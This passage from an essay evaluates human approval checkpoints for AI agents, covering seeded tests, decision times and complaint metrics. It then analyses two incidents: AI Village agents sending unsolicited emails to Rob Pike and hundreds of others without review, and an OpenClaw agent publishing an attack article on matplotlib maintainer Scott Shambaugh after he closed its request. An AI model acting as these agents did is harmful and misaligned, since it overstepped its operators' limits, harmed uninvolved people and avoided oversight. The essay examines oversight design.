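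The calculation also assumes that the test mistakes are as hard to catch as real ones. An invented patient with "URGENT SURGERY" in her notes is much easier to protect than one whose operation date appears only in a referral letter. Frequent tests can also make the manager more alert than usual, or more inclined to refuse good requests out of caution. The auditor should check her refusals of real requests over the same weeks.

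### Decision times, questions and complaints

The approval software already records how long each decision takes. The fuller screen for Thursday's appointments has more than 200 words, which would take most people about a minute to read. If the manager approved it after four seconds, she did not read it then, though she may have discussed the plan with a doctor beforehand. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is damning because nobody could read a patient's file in that time. A long decision time is much weaker evidence that the manager did read the request, since she may have opened it and left her desk.

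Another option is to ask her a question after she decides but before the agent acts, such as "Which patients have not received the message?" A wrong answer is a good reason to pause the action. She may also answer correctly by guessing. Asking four questions with three options each would reduce the chance of guessing them all to about 1 in 81, but four questions per request would be exhausting. If the questions are always the same, she also learns which lines to read. And she can know that three patients have heard nothing and approve the move anyway, so showing that she understood the request does not show that she gave their losses any weight.

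People affected by an action know what it did to them, so their complaints can expose faults that no approver could have seen. The patient who complained about change T-117 had objected in time, but the agent lost her reply overnight. The manager had already approved the plan by then, and even a manager with a perfect record on seeded tests would have done the same.

The number of complaints is a poor measure of harm because it also depends on how easy it is to complain. Suppose the agent harms 20 patients one month and 10 the next. If the clinic starts putting a phone number in every notice in the second month, and the share of harmed patients who complain rises from 5 to 40 percent, complaints rise from one to four even though harm fell by half. Phoning a random sample of affected patients each month avoids this problem.

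Wei You Pan's letter in The Business Times proposes judging a checkpoint by whether it catches serious problems, changes proposed actions, or adds delay without reducing risk. Changes are worth counting at the clinic because the manager's most useful response on Wednesday was to ask a doctor about the follow-ups, and an approval rate would not capture that. Pan also accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for accountability even if the approver rarely intervenes. That is a fair reason to keep one, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint protects anybody.

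### What the approval experiments score

All these tests depend on what counts as a bad request. In recent experiments on approval, researchers have mostly defined this from the principal's side. Yan adapted a distinction from AgentDojo, a test for AI agents, between an assigned task and actions that go beyond it. Yan counted calling the airport as overreach because the day's task did not include a call, and also counted reading bank activity to help with a trip budget as overreach. Hossain and colleagues likewise scored participants against the user's restrictions.

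These are sensible measures of whether an approver protects the principal. But a participant in Yan's study who refused a required action to spare a stranger would not have been counted as blocking overreach. *SEAM* did score harm to other people, but it tested agents, not the humans who approve their actions.

Four kinds of request show what is missing:

| | Wrongs nobody else | Wrongs somebody else |
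|---|---|---|
| Within the instruction | Move a routine check after proper notice | Move a pre-operative assessment without asking the patient, on the manager's order |
| Beyond the instruction | Tidy the manager's own diary for Friday | Cancel Friday's patients as well |

The experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues test whether people can tell the top row from the bottom one. An approver who did this perfectly but considered nothing else would approve both requests in the top row. Researchers need to compare the two columns within that row to find out whether approval protects other people.

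An experiment could do this with real but small stakes:

1. One group of participants plays the patients. Each gets £10 and states in advance which changes they would accept, and on what terms. They agree that they could lose part of the money.
2. A second group plays the managers, who earn a bonus if they clear the day.
3. Each manager decides on a series of requests. Most are harmless, but one is within the instruction and breaks a patient's terms. Approving it costs that patient £5.
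4. The researchers randomly vary whether the screen shows the patient's loss, and whether the approver earns the bonus.
5. They compare how often approvers refuse or change the harmful request with how often they refuse harmless ones.

The researchers would use the patients' own terms to determine which requests are bad, rather than guessing. With one harmful request per approver, the study would need just under 100 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in protection from 40 to 60 percent, and nearly 400 per group for a rise from 50 to 60 percent.

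Managers may worry less because they realise that participants who agree to risk £5 are not wronged in the way a patient is when she loses her operation. This weakness in the design is hard to avoid, but a clinic could partly make up for it by including similar requests in its own seeded tests, where the manager believes the patient is real.

### The email to Rob Pike

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents use their own computers to pursue a shared goal. On 22 December 2025, an organiser told the agents to do random acts of kindness. They then worked "almost entirely autonomously", according to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025). On Christmas Day, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 sent an email thanking Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. Pike said publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry.

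The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed what happened from the project's public transcripts. The agent reported at 18:37 UTC that it had found Pike's address in a published code change, and at 18:43 that it had sent the message. It then confirmed that the email had gone out by checking that its Sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. The organisers had set the goal, but no human reviewed or approved the email before it was sent.

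Pike received one of the hundreds of unsolicited emails that, according to AI Digest, went to developers and educators. The agents probably didn't need each recipient's consent, since people often thank strangers without asking first. The email to Pike also identified its sender as an AI and named the project. But the organisers had good reason to require approval. If 300 people each spent two minutes on an email they didn't want, they would lose ten hours in total, while an organiser could have answered "May we email several hundred strangers?" in a few seconds.

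The record was unusually complete but hard for an outsider to use. Willison could not easily find the email in the public replay, so he downloaded the data behind the page and had a coding agent search it.

After complaints from the developers Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, the agents switched to writing about "consent-based kindness" and building a prototype for people who opt in. The organisers also changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the change should probably have come sooner. In November, the project had already reported that its Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and most of the addresses were invented.

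The failure was in deciding which actions needed approval, and it happened after a clear warning. Approval rates, seeded tests and decision times would not have revealed it, because they measure only how an approver handles the requests that arrive. Complaints revealed it, but only after the agents had sent hundreds of emails. An auditor should therefore start by measuring coverage, the share of actions affecting outsiders that reach an approver at all, which appears to have been zero for the kindness emails. If 40 of 100 harmful actions reach an approver who stops 70 percent of those, the process stops only 28.

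The new prompt did not change that, since it works only if the agents follow it. Willison at first thought the organisers should disable the agents' email accounts instead, then realised that an agent with a web browser could sign up for a new account. An approval gate would have to control the browser as well as the mailbox.

### The article about Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to its code, and Shambaugh closed the request. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project requires the involvement of a human who understands any new code. The maintainers had also set this task aside for beginners.

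The agent then looked through his past contributions, published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to it under the closed request. The agent's comment there ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026). All this took about two hours, according to the agent's own log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). The log lists the commands the agent used to research "the target" and includes the lesson that "Research is weaponizable", but it records no request for approval.

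At first nobody knew who had given the agent its instructions. Its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator says the agent's main job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and that it was also supposed to blog frequently so the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its proposals, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

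The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the article before the agent published it. Nobody has verified the denial, and the operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", apparently with a "not" missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 percent chance that the operator ordered or approved the article, and a 5 percent chance that a human was posing as an AI. He bases this partly on the agent publishing the article eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity. That suggests software was running the account, but it does not rule out a message from the operator during those eight hours.

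Shambaugh thinks the answer matters little to the victims of such attacks. It matters more to an auditor, because a process that lacked a checkpoint needs a different remedy from one where the operator reviewed the article and was willing to let the agent attack someone.

The main person affected was Shambaugh. About a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side. The news site Ars Technica then published quotations he had never said, and admitted that an AI tool had made them up. An approver could hardly have predicted the false quotations, but the article's first lines made damage to his reputation foreseeable. Although critics do not ordinarily need the consent of the people they criticise, people do have a claim against false attacks on their character. Shambaugh describes the article as such an attack, so anyone reviewing it should have refused it, or at least checked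 its claims.

The public record showed what the agent did but not who was responsible, and it was incomplete about the agent's instructions. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and this agent's file included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". The operator did not know when someone, or the agent itself, had added or changed these lines.

The agent apologised but left the article online and kept submitting code to other projects. When the agent reported the negative reaction, the operator replied only that it "should act more professional". The operator left it running for six days after the article appeared. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, which hosted the agent's account, to preserve the evidence. The account then became inactive.

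If the operator's account is true, the failure began with the instruction to respond without asking. The instruction to blog about its work might cover a post about a rejected proposal, but the operator had set no limit on what the agent could publish about a named person. A human might have stepped in only when the agent reported comments, and the operator had already declined to deal with those reports. Shambaugh also had no effective way to object. For several days he could find no responsible person to contact, so he had to defend himself on his own blog.
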